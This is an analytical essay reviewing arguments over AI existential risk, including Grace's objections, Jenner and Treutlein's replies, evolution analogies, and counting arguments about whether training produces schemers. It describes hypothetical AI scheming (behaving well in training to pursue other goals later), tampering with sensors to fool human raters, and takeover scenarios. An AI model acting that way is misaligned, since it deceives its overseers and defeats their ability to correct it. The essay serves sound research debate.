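Grace suspects that "goal-directed" means different things in the first and second claims. The second claim works well for utility maximisers, because they have a reason to control anything that affects their score, which may be everything. She imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Their goals seem compatible, since everything could be a red cube, but the two are rivals if either project might fail for lack of energy.

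The reasons given for the first claim may support only a weaker kind of goal-directedness. Grace uses "pseudo-agent" for any machine that pushes towards a goal without being a utility maximiser. Every real agent is one, humans included, because exact maximisation takes more computation than any physical system can do. Pseudo-agents lie on a spectrum, with a thermostat at one end, a thermostat that also works the windows further along, and much further along a system that keeps your room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, paying for research and building a mining empire.

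Her objection concerns what she calls weak pseudo-agents, which are less like maximisers than people are but still useful. She imagines a robot that follows an enormous number of rules like "if you are in the hallway, move north". With enough good rules, it could reliably tidy a house. It would not look for strange new ways to do so, and it would have no urge to make itself more consistent, because none of its rules leads it to think about its own design.

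Buyers might prefer a less goal-directed system. If a maximiser with a slightly wrong goal would destroy the world, a weaker one would presumably cause smaller problems of the same kind, and customers would notice. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. Grace therefore expects the market to settle on a level of agency that does most of the job with tolerable side effects. She admits that this would probably be more agency than is good for society, since people other than the buyers would bear some of the harm.

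One of the Hear This Idea hosts suggested that systems with long-run goals would eventually win out because they are the ones that try to last. Grace agreed that this selection effect exists but doubted that it is the strongest one. She said that animals with long-term plans might survive better, yet people have bred huge numbers of cows, which do not plan far ahead, because they taste good.

She also doubts that coherence arguments show where a muddled system would end up. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, rates bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices an inconsistency in how it treats oranges and pears and decides to rate them equally. It now prefers bananas to oranges, and its preferences still run in a circle. A proponent can reply that a system able to revise itself many times will continue until it finds nothing left to fix.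 That is plausible for an intelligent system that wants to revise itself, but the tidying robot does not want to. The pressure toward coherence is also finite, so one would need to know how fast it works and how much goal-directedness a disaster requires. Grace does not know either of these, and she points out that proponents do not either.

Jenner and Treutlein reply by dropping utility maximisation. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably achieves some objective. The risk then depends on how hard the objective is. A car that drives itself from one place to another can be goal-directed in this sense and harmless. But if nobody can currently achieve an objective, a system that reliably achieves it must find a route that people have not found, and Jenner and Treutlein expect most such routes to include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating humans. They think people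 will keep setting harder objectives. Some are hard in themselves, such as preventing all disease. Others become hard through competition, as when both parties in an election use AI to place their advertising and each has to beat the other.

This answers the tidying robot example well, since that robot could never cure a disease that doctors cannot. It answers the general objection less well, because a new route need not be dangerous. Chess programs find moves that no grandmaster would consider, and those moves affect nothing outside the game. Jenner and Treutlein's claim about "most routes" also resembles the inference that Garfinkel criticised, from what most possible designs would do to what a particular process will produce. Jenner and Treutlein accept that safe routes should exist, but say that nobody yet knows how to make an AI keep to them when the objective is very hard. Their evidence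 is that present systems routinely have unintended side effects.

Their definition also counts an AI that only gives advice, together with the people who follow the advice, as a single goal-directed system. That makes the first claim easy to accept, but the danger then comes from the side effects of a plan rather than from anything the AI wants, so reasons for expecting an AI to want bad things are no longer directly relevant.

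They also accept that buyers would avoid systems they knew to be harmful, but they worry that people would not know, either because the harm builds up unnoticed or because methods that worked on weaker systems suddenly stop working. (Garfinkel and his questioners disagreed about much the same thing.) As for how much goal-directedness a disaster needs, they think that making the world permanently safe from dangerous AI is so hard that any system able to do it would be dangerous by default. They admit that this rests on intuition and that disagreement about it could be decisive.

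Carlsmith, a proponent of the argument, later distinguished "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness, so critics are not the only ones to point out that the word covers more than one thing.

### How close an AI's values need to be

Grace told the podcast Hear This Idea that she felt perhaps most hopeful about the second claim, that AI systems would have bad goals, although she raises more than twice as many objections to the third, that they could overpower humans. To her, the most important question was how close AI developers would get to giving an AI human values if they tried.

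Grace argues that human values span a range. People would probably still disagree after any amount of reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. An AI whose values lay within that range would be no worse, on average, than some other human being in charge. The acceptable range may be wider still, since incentives keep most wicked people from doing anything very terrible, although it would be narrower for creatures powerful enough to ignore those incentives. Proponents therefore have to show that alignment won't be close enough, not just that it will be imperfect.

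Jenner and Treutlein agree that some small errors are harmless, and a short calculation shows which ones. Let U(s) be the true value to humans of an outcome s, and let V(s) be the score the AI gives it. Suppose U(s) and V(s) differ by at most ε for every outcome. Let a be the outcome best for humans and b the outcome with the highest score, which the AI chooses.

1. U(b) ≥ V(b) − ε, because the two scores for b differ by at most ε.
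2. V(b) ≥ V(a), because the AI scores nothing higher than b.
3. V(a) ≥ U(a) − ε, because the two scores for a differ by at most ε.

Together these give U(b) ≥ U(a) − 2ε, so the AI's choice is at most 2ε worse than the best possible one. If people would rate every outcome from 0 to 100 and the AI's scores were never more than one point off, it would choose an outcome within two points of the best, however powerful it was. The same bound holds when the AI chooses between gambles, because averaging over outcomes cannot make the error in its scores larger than ε.

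The important condition is that the error must be small for every outcome. Suppose there are a million outcomes, and the AI's score is off by 0.01 on all but one. The exception is worth 0 to humans, but the AI scores it at 101. The average error is still only about 0.01, and a test on a few thousand randomly chosen outcomes would almost certainly miss the exception. An AI that searches all million outcomes for the highest score will pick the worthless one.

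Jenner and Treutlein expect real errors to be of this second kind. Their example is an AI that tampers with all the sensors so that everything looks fine when it is not. Because people rate outcomes by what they can see, a system trained on their ratings could have excellent values in ordinary situations and still give the tampering the highest rating. Everyone involved would hate the result if they knew about it, whatever their other disagreements.

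The example also answers Grace's hope that more data will shrink the error. More ratings make the AI better at predicting what people will approve of, but the ratings do not distinguish a good outcome from a convincing fake. Grace asked what an almost human yet catastrophic value system could look like and suggested, with some scepticism, an AI with a slightly different concept of justice. An AI that tampers with the sensors is a much better example.

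But such an error does damage only if the AI searches for the highest score. A weak pseudo-agent that does roughly what it has seen people do would rarely come across the one bad outcome in a million. So this part of the second claim depends on whether the first is true. Jenner and Treutlein acknowledge that training will probably not produce an agent that pursues the training signal itself, and that things might turn out fine in practice for that reason.

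Grace acknowledges that the gap could also become large if training accidentally produced a system that had quite different goals, understood its situation and pretended to have the intended ones. She accepts that this would make its values almost arbitrary, and Jenner and Treutlein complain that she gives no reason to think it unlikely. In the podcast she offered a reason to doubt the usual story, in which the system behaves well in order to survive. Her reason was that training changes the system a little whether or not people like what it did, so it has no simple choice between survival and destruction. It would have to work out which of two sets of changes it preferred, which seems to require understanding its own workings. She then raised a possible objection, that good behaviour might lead to smaller changes or an earlier end to training, and said she did not know the subject well enough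 to settle it.

### Faces, and goals that end soon

A proponent might say that the range of acceptable values is tiny. Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that value is fragile, meaning that leaving a single component out of human values can lead to an awful future. Without a dislike of boredom, for instance, the best future by the remaining values might be one perfect moment repeated forever.

Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks wrong at once. But a machine trained on many photographs doesn't leave out the nose the way a child drawing from memory does, and she points to a website of computer-generated portraits, almost none of them visibly deformed. She guesses that people in 2009 still expected someone to write human values down, and that they kept their conclusion about fragility after machine learning had made that method obsolete. If an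 AI learned her values as well as it learns faces, she thinks it might carry them out better than she does.

The main reply is that making typical faces is a different task from making the best possible one. A face generator imitates the many faces it has seen, but proponents worry about AI that does better than any human, for which there are no examples to imitate. Jenner and Treutlein say that the obvious way to go beyond the examples is to have a second program score the attempts and then search for the highest score. When people do this with a program that recognises faces, the highest-scoring image is not a face. One of the Hear This Idea hosts made the same point about programs that recognise dogs, which classify ordinary pictures well, although the picture they are most certain about tends to be a hallucinatory mess.

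Grace first responded that if the maximised version looks wrong and another looks right, people will use the one that looks right. She accepted that the problem would be real for a system that had escaped human control and was maximising for itself. It could also arise earlier, if developers use such a score to train a system past human ability on tasks where they cannot easily spot wrong results.

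The face example also leaves out motivation. An AI could model human values as accurately as it models faces and still not act on them. Grace granted this when the hosts raised it. Jenner and Treutlein think an AI might well know that it was not doing what people wanted, but that this would make no difference unless developers had found a way to use that knowledge to direct it. The example does refute the older worry that human values are too complex for a machine to learn.

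Grace's last objection to the second claim is that a bad goal is dangerous only if it is long-term. A player who cares most about winning her current timed chess game shouldn't spend that time raising money for better chess training. People rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so companies may have little reason to build AI that does, and it is unclear whether training for short tasks would produce long-term goals by accident.

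Jenner and Treutlein answer that people do have goals that stretch over a century, and that goals spanning a few years would be enough anyway. If an AI could take over the world within a year, which they consider a generous estimate of the time needed, then taking over might be the natural way to achieve a goal due in three years. This reply assumes that a takeover would be quick and easy, which is the subject of the third claim.

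### Whether being smarter is enough

Introductions to AI risk often begin with the claim that humans dominate other species because they are more intelligent. Grace thinks this misdescribes what happened. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an American of average intelligence today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge that other people discovered and passed on, and from the banks and communications that let strangers work together. Grace writes that human-level intelligence without any of that gets you "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes."

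Grace argues that an AI somewhat smarter than one person should not be expected to match what a whole society can do. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Grace allows an exception for problems that depend on the single best mind. If no human can solve a mathematical problem, an AI can surpass all of humanity on it by being only slightly better than the best mathematician.

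Grace herself gives reasons to doubt the objection. An AI can read most of what people have written down, and she guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. Karnofsky's point about copying also weakens it, since a hundred thousand copies of a capable AI would be more like the Manhattan Project than like a single von Neumann. Part of the objection still holds, because much of Bob's power depends on his being able to hold a job, own things and have others listen to him. People might not give AI systems those rights, and the income from an AI's work would normally go to its owner.

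Grace also objects that AI agents should be compared with people who have AI tools. An AI agent that made pictures in late 2022 would have been far faster than an artist of 2015, but hardly faster than an artist using the image generators of 2022. An agent keeps some advantages because it can shape every step to fit the final goal and avoids the friction of using a tool. Someone good at mental arithmetic similarly does sums that others wouldn't bother to get out a calculator for. Grace thinks this helps with buying groceries but makes little difference to a large investment, where anyone would use a calculator. She notes that people can't verify an AI's values, which gives them a reason to prefer a person with AI tools to an agent that performs about equally well.

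Even a capable AI with odd goals might not find a takeover worthwhile. Grace would like some good romance, and controlling the universe would help a little if it took no effort, but it would be so hard that she never considers it. A takeover would presumably be easier for an AI, but proponents need it to be so much easier that an absurd plan becomes the best one available. It is fair to ask for evidence of that, but the objection is weaker than it seems. If thousands of systems have different goals, the danger remains as long as a few powerful ones find a takeover worthwhile, even if most do not.

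In both interviews Grace suggested thinking about this in terms of cognitive labour, the total amount of thinking that people and machines do. AI will add an enormous amount. One can then ask what fraction of it goes toward pursuing goals, what fraction of that goes toward goals people oppose, and how much of that goes toward gaining power. A misaligned system that must do useful work to keep running would spend most of its thinking on that work.

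Jenner and Treutlein answer these objections together, saying that they concern AI slightly more capable than one person, whereas their own version of the argument is about AI that keeps improving until it can overpower everyone. If so, most of what Grace says about the third claim describes a delay in reaching that point. They add that the argument requires only that some important tasks have a lot of room for improvement beyond human performance, and they think taking over the world is one of them.

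A commenter on their reply pointed out that the ability needed for a takeover rises over time. An AI that could conquer the world of 2022 might fail in a later world with better methods of control and other AI systems to monitor it. By analogy, a modern soldier could defeat many soldiers of an earlier century, but weapons have improved for everyone and no single soldier can take over a country. One of the two authors conceded that their response to the third claim did not address this well.

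The author offered two other reasons for worry. Progress might be too fast for defences to keep up, which relies again on the assumption that Garfinkel had questioned. Or people might still own the economy on paper but find it increasingly hard to get what they want, without any AI noticeably breaking the law. The second reason doesn't require a takeover plan and fits Grace's gradual route. But it is a different argument from the claim that a growing gap in ability must end in defeat, and its supporters have to explain why people with capable AI tools of their own could not correct the drift.

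The commenter's point is close to Grace's comparison with people who have tools, and it seems to be the central disagreement about the third claim. If defensive AI improves as fast as dangerous AI, general gains in capability do not favour a takeover. That depends on whether the defensive systems are trustworthy and whether different AI systems would collude, and neither side had an answer. Grace told Hear This Idea that such a balance might not be a long-term solution, but buying time is useful if one expects to find another solution in the next round.

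### The same argument about corporations

Grace's final objection is that the argument proves too much. She restates it with corporations in place of AI systems. Corporations are likely to be goal-directed, because that is profitable. Their goals are not quite human goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and a company that only maximised its revenue might do well for a time before it harmed society. They can do many things that no individual can, and they seek power. The same steps lead to the conclusion that the future will very likely be bad. Yet people generally regard corporations as a source of serious problems, not an existential threat.

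One could answer that corporations consist of people, who restrain them, or that corporations are not intelligent or consistent enough to be so dangerous. Grace replies that the original argument should mention these things, since as it stands it does not distinguish AI from corporations. She told van der Merwe and Stafforini that the parallel shows that the argument as stated is insufficient, but doesn't show that AI is safe. In the podcast she mentioned another possible answer, that corporations are in fact taking over and destroying humanity, only very slowly, in which case AI might speed them up.

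Jenner and Treutlein argue that corporations have no clear way to become more powerful than humanity. Each has relatively few people, who share only some of its aims and waste much of their effort through poor coordination. A company with two million employees has about 0.025% of the world's eight billion people. AI systems might not have these limits. Jenner and Treutlein do think that economic competition could lead to very bad outcomes in the long run, but they expect this to happen much more slowly than AI is gaining capabilities.

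This is a convincing reason to treat companies and AI differently, and Grace's own list already contained part of it. Her third claim mentions recursive self-improvement and far greater intelligence, neither of which obviously applies to a company, and she concedes that a couple of pieces do not carry over. The parallel is a stronger objection to the view that the first two claims nearly settle the matter. People already live among powerful, goal-directed organisations whose aims differ from theirs, and they have kept the resulting problems more or less under control. Whether they could do the same with AI depends on how much more powerful it becomes. Grace thinks AI might well produce agents powerful enough to be an existential risk, but she objects that the argument gives no indication of how powerful they would have to be.

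## The argument as evolution analogies and counting arguments

Part of Grace's second claim was that there are theoretical reasons to expect training to give an AI a different goal from the intended one. A group of researchers who are optimistic about alignment dispute those reasons. They say proponents have two main ones. The first is that evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet people use contraception, so training will also fail to produce the intended goal. The second is that far more possible goals are bad than good, so training will probably produce a bad one. If neither argument works, the optimists say, there is little reason to expect AI systems to turn against the people who trained them.

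In 2023 Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5%, published a long reply to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky. Later that year he and Nora Belrose, another machine-learning researcher, launched the website AI Optimists with the essay "AI is easy to control". Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who is much more pessimistic, notes in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that the essay puts the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%.

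### What evolution selected and what it produced

The evolution argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection favoured those of our ancestors who left the most descendants.
2. It produced people who want other things, such as sex and sweet food, which used to go together with leaving descendants.
3. Once people had contraception, the two came apart. By 2022 South Korea's fertility rate had fallen to 0.78 children per woman.
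4. Training selects AI systems for behaviour that developers like. It will probably also produce systems that want something else, and the difference will show once they have new powers.

Pope mainly objects that evolution and training act on different things. Training uses gradient descent, which measures how far a network's output was from the desired one and slightly adjusts every number in the network to reduce the gap. Natural selection can change only genes. The genes build a brain with some hard-wired rewards and an ability to learn. The brain then picks up its desires from experience, and what it learns does not pass back into the genes. Pope compared shaping desires through genes to steering a plane to a particular airport when you can only choose the shape of its fuselage at take-off.

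Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the same point in terms of machine learning in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI. They compare evolution to a process that trains an algorithm, which then trains a network. It is unsurprising, they argue, if the network's quirks are hard to predict from the outer process's objective, but this shows little about a network that developers train directly. They think human learning is a closer parallel because, like training, it changes the connections that produce behaviour. For example, a child who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

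Yudkowsky's favourite example is ice cream, which people like more than any of the foods they evolved to eat. Pope explained that people inherited reward circuits for sugar, fat and salt because ancestors who ate these things left more descendants. Eating ice cream sets off the circuits and makes a person keener to eat it again, so someone who never got the reward would never acquire the taste. Pope concluded that developers should not reward an AI for bad actions. He admitted that this is not easy, because developers often use a learned scoring program without knowing exactly what it scores highly. They may therefore end up rewarding the sensor-tampering AI from Jenner and Treutlein's reply to Grace.

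Pope also pointed out that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not make them desire it. An AI trained on human writing, by contrast, will have a concept of human values while its developers are still shaping what it pursues. Training could therefore give the AI the intended goal, but this does not show that it will.

Some people on the other side accept much of this. Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), uses evolution as a loose analogy, but says in a footnote that it brings in "tons of confounding" factors. Evolution selects values only indirectly, by selecting genes that build brains that learn them. A commenter on Byrnes's post, who disagreed with the optimists on several points, also called evolution a misleading analogy for many aspects of alignment.

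Soares objected in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* to Belrose and Pope calling neural networks "white boxes", because having a network's numbers is very different from understanding what goes on inside it. Pope replied below the post that Soares had misunderstood. He argued that a method that can adjust every number gives better control than one that cannot, even if the person using it has no idea how the network works. Pope is right about control over the behaviour that training measures, but Soares was worried about behaviour that training does not measure.

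Proponents can give up the close parallel with evolution and keep a weaker claim, that selecting for something does not guarantee that the result will pursue it. The human case establishes this, whatever the mechanism, because evolution selected hard for one thing and produced minds that pursue another. But one example does not show how often this happens, so it cannot support Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty.

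The optimists' preferred parallel, human learning within a lifetime, also gives some reason for concern. Carlsmith's report opens with a politician who claims to care deeply about a voter's pet issue, a job candidate who professes excitement about widgets and a child who claims to be very sorry. These people learned from direct feedback during their own lives, and part of what they learned was to say whatever gets a good response. Similarly, when medieval Europe condemned lending at interest, some merchants disguised interest as currency-exchange fees.

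Proponents also use evolution to predict a sudden jump in capability, which they call the sharp left turn. Evolution worked slowly for a very long time, then produced human minds whose learning and culture improved far faster than genes could. They argue that AI training might similarly create something inside the AI that improves much faster than training does. Pope replied in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that developers could repeat this only by deliberately building an inner learner with no human values in its objective, giving it billions of times more optimising power than the outer training process, and letting it run unsupervised.

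The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution provides no evidence* that a fully explained historical case can still be evidence about other cases, since dismissing it would rule out most arguments from past cases. Another reader later asked whether models that reason at great length before answering now come close to meeting Pope's conditions. The best answer was that training can still act on the content of that reasoning, and that each new chain of reasoning starts from a model that already represents human values. Neither is true of a human child, so the parallel is still loose.

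### Counting the goals that survive training

According to a counting argument, an AI will probably have bad goals because far more possible goals are bad than good. Garfinkel had answered the simplest version with an example about aeroplane windows, and Carlsmith credits him with the similar point that most arrangements of car parts are not a car, but engineers still build cars. Carlsmith therefore considers a version that allows for the selection developers make, by counting only the AIs that do well in training.

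This version concerns scheming, where an AI behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later. Carlsmith calls it the strict counting argument:

1. An AI that does well in training without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. If developers reward it for collecting gold coins, it has to want gold coins, or something very closely linked to them, or the reward itself.
2. An AI that schemes can have almost any long-term goal. Whether it wants paperclips, staples or happiness for all time, doing well in training now may help it gain the power to get them later.
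3. So, among AIs that do well in training, there are more possible schemers than non-schemers.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Step 2 depends on scheming being a good strategy, which Carlsmith thinks is uncertain. Training might keep changing the AI's goals no matter how well it behaves, or the opportunity to seize power might come too late to be worth waiting for.

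He does not accept the move from step 3 to step 4 either. If Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that does not make it ten times more likely that he ate Chinese food last night, because he may prefer Mexican. Training might similarly favour non-schemers as a class, even if there are few of them. Carlsmith also shows that selection can quickly overcome large numbers. If there were 2<sup>100</sup> schemers for every non-schemer, and each training step removed half of the remaining schemers, the ratio would be one to one after 100 steps. A very large model may go through more than a million steps.

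But this calculation works only if training selects against schemers at each step. If schemers and non-schemers behave identically and get the same score, more steps will not separate them. Carlsmith thinks it might select against them, because a schemer has to spend effort working out why it should behave well and watching for a chance to misbehave.

He is persuaded by a vaguer argument, which he calls the hazy counting argument. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still do well in training, so the possibility that training will select one deserves substantial weight unless there is some further reason to think it won't. He admits that this is unprincipled, but the number of ways still has some influence on him. He would not give such weight to a single specific motive, such as an AI behaving well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises.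 He estimates a chance of about 25% that training will produce a schemer, assuming standard methods and a model that pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and is somewhat better than humans.

### The same reasoning applied to arithmetic

Belrose and Pope attacked both versions in February 2024, in AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They rely mainly on a parody. A neural network overfits when it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. A network that succeeds on new examples must compute a fairly specific function, whereas an overfitting network can do almost anything on them. Overfitting networks therefore outnumber networks that succeed on new examples, and by the strict argument training should produce an overfitting one.

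Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible addition problems (10,000 × 10,000) and 19,999 possible answers (0 to 19,998), so there are 19,999<sup>100,000,000</sup> ways to assign an answer to every problem, a number with about 430 million digits. The network trained on 992 of these problems. Fixing their answers leaves 19,999<sup>99,999,008</sup> assignments that fit the training data perfectly, which is still a number with about 430 million digits.

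A typical one of these assignments has a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting each new sum right, so it would get only about 5,000 of the remaining 100 million right. The share of assignments that get more than half of them right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Yet the real network learned to add numbers it had never seen.

Neural networks can represent the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained some that do, by rewarding them for doing badly on a separate set of examples. These networks were almost perfect on the training data but close to random guessing on new data, and many had weights close to those of networks that work. Ordinary training avoided them and reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples. Larger networks can represent more bad functions, but they usually do better on new examples, and never worse, if developers adjust the training settings to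 match.

This objection is stronger than the one about car parts. Engineers can reject a heap of parts because it doesn't drive, but a network that overfits and one that doesn't both get every training example right, so they have the same training score. Something else about gradient descent favours the networks that work on new examples. So a proponent cannot conclude that scheming is likely merely because schemers and honest systems would score the same.

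Belrose and Pope also parodied the hazy argument. In their version, a model can overfit in many ways, so overfitting deserves substantial weight unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Carlsmith replied that this would have been a sensible view for someone who knew nothing about how networks behave. He returned to the example of Bob, who one evening could choose among a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and an escape room, and went golfing. A guess based on the number of venues of each kind would have been wrong, but that is little reason to distrust a similar guess about where Bob eats. Carlsmith said that to make a stronger case, Belrose and Pope would have to name the property that makes training avoid overfitting and show that schemers lack it.

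That is a good reply to the claim that the parody refutes the hazy argument, but it means the count is only a weak starting point, which any real evidence about what training favours would soon outweigh.

### Which things to count

Belrose and Pope trace both arguments to the principle of indifference, the rule that possible outcomes should get equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The result of applying the rule depends on how one divides up the possibilities. The rule works for the six faces of a die because people design dice to land on each face equally often, but it fails for all the positions in which a die could come to rest, because dice almost never balance on a corner.

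The standard illustration is a puzzle by the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle of radius 1, with its corners on the circle. What is the probability that a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, is longer than a side of the triangle?

- Choose the two endpoints at random. Turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first endpoint. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if the second endpoint falls on the opposite arc. The probability is 1/3.
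- Choose a random radius and a random point on it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. The sides of the triangle are at a distance of 1/2 from the centre, and chords closer to the centre are longer. The probability is 1/2.
- Choose a random point anywhere inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its middle. The chord is longer than a side if the point is less than 1/2 from the centre, which is a region with a quarter of the circle's area. The probability is 1/4.

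Each method spreads probability evenly over something, and the geometry of circles doesn't determine which method is correct. In 2026 a critic of counting arguments applied the puzzle to AI, arguing that counting goals means choosing one way to describe a complicated system, and that an even spread over goals need not be an even spread over anything that training acts on. The critic did not reject counting entirely, and distrusted confident predictions of good outcomes as much as confident predictions of bad ones.

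A commenter replied that almost any reasonable way of measuring the possibilities would give friendly goals a tiny share. This has some force, since Bertrand's three answers all lie between 1/4 and 1/2, which tells us something about whether long chords are common. The critic answered that, of all the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs, yet selection produces legs easily. An outcome can have a small share under every even-handed measure and still be very likely under the process that actually runs. Nobody knows how hard it is to build a training process that reliably favours AI systems that leave people alive.

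Belrose and Pope also consider a possible defence of the counting argument. The philosopher Michael Huemer allows us to spread probability evenly, but only over the possibilities most basic to explaining the outcome. If an AI had a separate "goal slot" that directed the rest of its abilities, the possible contents of that slot might qualify. Belrose and Pope expect no such slot, because training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts. They think an AI learns many habits that depend on context, and that people later describe some patterns of its behaviour as goals.

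Their example is a hospital planner that generates many surgical plans and picks the one a second program rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it would pick one the second program misjudges, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating. It would not plot to blackmail the hospital. The example shows that a system can contain an objective without pursuing it cleverly, but the planner doesn't understand its situation, and Carlsmith's argument is about AI that does. He replied that a person who books a flight to New York has an explicit goal that explains the booking. The pair said they did not mean to deny that some AIs would be well described as having goals. So their case against counting goals is strongest for systems that are barely goal-directed, and much of Grace's first claim depends on the same point.

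### Counting programs

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, said that the parody counts functions, the possible assignments of answers to questions, when it should count the ways of implementing them. A simple function has far more implementations than a complicated one, because a short program leaves more room for bits that don't affect the output.

The addition example shows how much this matters. Suppose that all programs are strings of the same great length, that every string is equally likely, and that a program ignores any bits it does not need. Storing one answer out of 19,999 takes about 14.3 bits, so a program that memorises the 992 training answers as a list must fix about 14,200 bits. If a program that adds takes 500 bits, the adding programs outnumber the memorising ones by about 2<sup>13,700</sup> to one, even though the memorising programs can give any answer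 to every other sum. With this way of counting, the argument correctly predicts that networks will learn to add.

Byrnes explained in a comment on the essay how the same reasoning could still favour schemers. It takes fewer bits to specify only that an AI has a goal, and let the leftover bits determine which one, than to specify that its goal is helpfulness. If the AI understands its situation, almost any goal will lead it to give the right answers in training, so the vaguer specification does just as well. On this view, the argument from the number of goals and the argument from their simplicity are the same.

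This repairs the logic, but it assumes that training works roughly like drawing a random program. Belrose objected that gradient descent searches over the numbers in a network of fixed structure, size and running time, not over programs of varying length. Another commenter wondered what counting adds once programs are weighted by simplicity. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the true value is near 0.6.

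Even if training favours simplicity, schemers may not benefit. Carlsmith made a rough calculation for a model with a trillion parameters. He assumed that at most 1% of them represent concepts as complex as honesty, and that the model knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes up at most a millionth of the parameters, so a schemer whose simpler goal avoids one saves no more than that. He also supposed that the model can take at most 10,000 steps in a row for each input, and that a schemer needs ten of them, or a thousandth, to work out why it should behave well. The share of steps used is therefore about a thousand times as large as the share of parameters saved. The inputs are guesses, and Byrnes thought the extra reasoning might be negligible for an AI that is already good at planning.

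Alex Turner, who wrote two papers on the mathematics of power-seeking and now calls himself an expert on irrelevant counting arguments, published a memo in March 2024 that grew out of a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay. He argued that the count that matters is the share of possible settings of a network's parameters that produce a schemer, and said nobody knows how to work it out. Hubinger agreed that researchers don't understand those settings well enough. He said he had used the mathematics to expose a mistake in the parody, and was more optimistic about settling the question by experiment. There is a separate dispute about whether Hubinger and others had earlier argued from the wrong count.

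Turner thought that misleading words had done similar damage elsewhere. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that reinforcement learning looked unpromising as a way to make AI safe, because it typically creates a system that seeks to maximise a reward signal. Turner replied that the "reward" is a number that controls how strongly training changes the network, and that nothing guarantees the network will seek it. Reinforcement learning later became one of the main tools for making chatbots behave. Turner's objection to Bostrom's inference is fair, though an AI could still come to seek reward, which Carlsmith treats as only one of several possible outcomes of training.

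Turner carefully limited his claim. He argued that some reasons for pessimism are bad, not that alignment is easy. He discussed models that learn to predict text and then receive light training from human feedback, and excluded those that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. Developers now routinely train models to carry out long tasks on their own, so the exclusion covers much of what people currently worry about. He was still concerned about people turning AI into agents for large projects, competitive pressure to automate decisions, and misuse by governments.

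Belrose and Pope also put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less". The failure of the counting argument cannot justify a figure that low, because it removes a reason to expect scheming without giving a reason to rule it out. They need positive evidence that training disfavours schemers, but they offered only a short list and promised more. One item is that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically on a subtle cue. Carlsmith thought evidence of this kind much more interesting than the debate about indifference. A proponent could answer that the schemer's underlying aim stays the same throughout. Counting alone therefore supports neither Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty nor Belrose and Pope's 0.1%.

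### The charge that nothing could refute it

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book says that the preferences of a mature AI are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, however its developers train it. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares this with creationists who calculate that a working protein could never arise by chance. The creationists leave out selection and the resemblance between working proteins, which means that a small change to one often produces another. For example, the proteins we use to see red and green are about 96% alike. Gyges says AI developers similarly start from existing systems and human writing rather than picking minds at random.

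The protein example is a fair answer to anyone who really imagines a random draw from all possible minds. But natural selection found working proteins because broken ones had visible consequences. The argument about scheming concerns a fault that has no visible consequences during training, and the overfitting example answers it much better than the protein one.

Barnett and colleagues find a similar inference in the book's online appendix, where Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI might play a friendly role for many possible reasons, and that most of the goals behind such role-playing would end badly if the AI pursued them hard. Barnett and colleagues respond with the example of a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office. Many goals could explain the cookies, including a plan to poison everyone, and one could even say that most of the possible goals are not generous. They argue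 that nobody should believe there is a plot without specific evidence of one.

The example is a good argument against treating a list of possible motives as evidence, but it is less reassuring about AI. People have watched other humans share food all their lives and know that poisoners are rare. There is no such record for AI systems powerful enough to gain from betraying people.

Barnett and colleagues complain more generally that no observation could refute the theory. Under it, they say, bad behavior by an AI confirms that its drives are alien, while good behavior shows only that training taught it to behave well. They call the method closer to theology than to science. Some readers replied that an argument about more capable systems can be sound before those systems exist, and that weak systems would not show a failure that requires great ability. Another thought the word "alien" was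 a distraction, since a single human with selfish aims and superhuman abilities would be dangerous enough.

The complaint is fair against anyone who counts bad behaviour as evidence for the theory but refuses to count good behaviour against it. Good behaviour should count as some evidence against the theory, most of all in systems too weak to plan a deception, and less as systems get better at telling when they are being tested.

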